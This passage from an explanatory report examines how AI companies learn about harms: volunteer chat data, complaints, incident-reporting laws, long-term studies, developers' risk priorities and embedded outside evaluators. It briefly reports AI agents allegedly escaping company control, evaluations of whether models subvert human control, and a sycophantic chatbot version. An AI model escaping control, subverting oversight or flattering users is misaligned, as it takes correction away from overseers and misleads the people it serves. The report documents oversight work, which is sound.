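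Williams and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a company would lose by relying on volunteers. They repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. On average, the predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private records. Consenting volunteers can therefore supply much of the information, at least about chatbots. The privacy objection is a good reason to limit monitoring, but not to abandon it. If a company removes names from its records, however, it cannot warn the person whose conversation went wrong.

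### Complaints and incident reports

People in any circumstances can complain, including bystanders if they know whom to contact. Unlike a test, a complaint can reveal a condition the company had never considered. But people complain only about harms they notice. A shop owner who doesn't know that her website leaks addresses won't report it, and neither will a customer who doesn't know that his agent bargained badly.

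Complaints give a company a distorted picture of what is going wrong, because victims are less likely to report hidden faults than obvious ones. Suppose two faults each harm 1,000 people. If one victim in ten complains about the obvious fault and one in 500 about the hidden fault, the company receives 100 complaints about the first and two about the second. It will probably fix the obvious fault and may never investigate the other. To correct the distortion, it would have to check a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

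Complaints also need to reach someone who can compare them. Hospitals with Therac-25s learned this when AECL told them it knew of no similar injuries. Laws on incident reporting are meant to help. The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition of a serious incident, which includes one that leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, or serious damage to property, so serious harm to one user is enough. Article 73 requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days.

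The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 of the Act, which already applies, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither set of duties is likely to cover a small loss, such as a wrongly booked flight.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers an injury caused by losing control of a model, but much of the definition depends on catastrophic risk. The law sets that at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. New York's RAISE Act has a similar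 focus and gives developers 72 hours to report. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawfare notes that both laws set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to spare smaller companies.

A teenager's dependence on a chatbot would probably not count under either state law. Another California law, SB 243, comes closer to covering it. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The count will include crises a chatbot detected, but not those it missed or made worse.

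Prosecutors can also reveal incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The court has not tested that claim, which concerns agents escaping the company's control more than products failing customers.

### Following people for years

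Researchers can detect some harms only by following the same people for a long time. A company that relied on complaints would not have connected a dial painter's bone cancer with a job she had left decades earlier. Long-term studies can reveal the effects of long use and show which people are most susceptible, but they cannot protect the participants, who have already been exposed.

For common conditions, a study also needs many people and a fair comparison. Suppose 10 percent of people become depressed in a year, and heavy use of an AI companion raises this to 12 percent. Researchers would need about 3,800 heavy users and as many similar non-users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI was much smaller.

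AI companies also replace their models every few months. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days. A ten-year study would therefore measure the effects of many models, and its results would arrive too late to change most of them. The results could still show whether relying on an AI system for companionship harms people, whichever model they use.

Content moderators would be the easiest group to follow, because their employers already have records of their exposure. The study would have to continue after moderators left the job, because some African moderators said their symptoms grew worse after they left.

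### What agent developers put first

Producers may learn of a harm and still not deal with it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of agent products. Each developer ranked five risks and explained the order. The researchers also asked them to draw the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, and what they had done about each.

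The developers generally gave priority to risks that threatened the product or the business. Fourteen mentioned the agent's performance, 13 mentioned adoption, 12 mentioned failures after release and 11 mentioned legal compliance. They paid less attention to more distant effects, such as lost jobs and users' privacy. One developer postponed work on people's excessive trust in the agent because that work was "much longer along the road map".

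In the interviews, fourteen developers raised the privacy risk that an agent would leak personal information or trade secrets, but they were mainly thinking of company files and customer data. One ranked this risk highly because clients were always concerned about it. A harm can therefore rank higher when it affects someone with influence over the product, and bystanders usually have no such influence.

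Cost and divided responsibility were also obstacles. Twenty-two developers said that safeguards made engineering more expensive, and 15 described risks that they thought were at least partly someone else's responsibility. Ten had trouble assessing risks at all, for instance because they could not get enough realistic examples from a client.

All 35 developers worked for one company, on products used mostly in areas such as customer support and information technology, so developers of consumer agents may have different priorities. Lee and colleagues also recruited people who had already worked on risks, and other developers may think about them less. The counts show what people brought up in an interview of about an hour, and someone who did not mention privacy may still care about it. The study is good evidence of how business priorities can lead developers to treat a harm as less important,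 but not of how often this happens across the industry.

### Embedded outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month. According to NPR, six companies promised in the accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

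Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR will assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data.

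Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has business ties to Anthropic that make it less independent. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already ran a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

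OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors with narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

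The assessors have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

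More access would not necessarily help ordinary users, because the programme has other aims. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI says its initial assessments concern models "during training and internal use". Apollo's four questions are all about subversion. According to The Decoder, Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside testing similarly covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. These could affect far more people than a bad bargain or a leaking website, so giving them priority is reasonable, but evaluators looking for them may never see the smaller harms.

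Transluce's review could help ordinary users indirectly, because it will examine which behaviours OpenAI's tests cover. A similar review in early 2025 might have revealed that no release test measured sycophancy. METR's broader task at Anthropic could also include harm to customers, if its six researchers choose to spend time on it. They would have to look for it in complaints and usage records, because they will be working on company laptops in Anthropic's offices and will mostly use its agents as the staff do.
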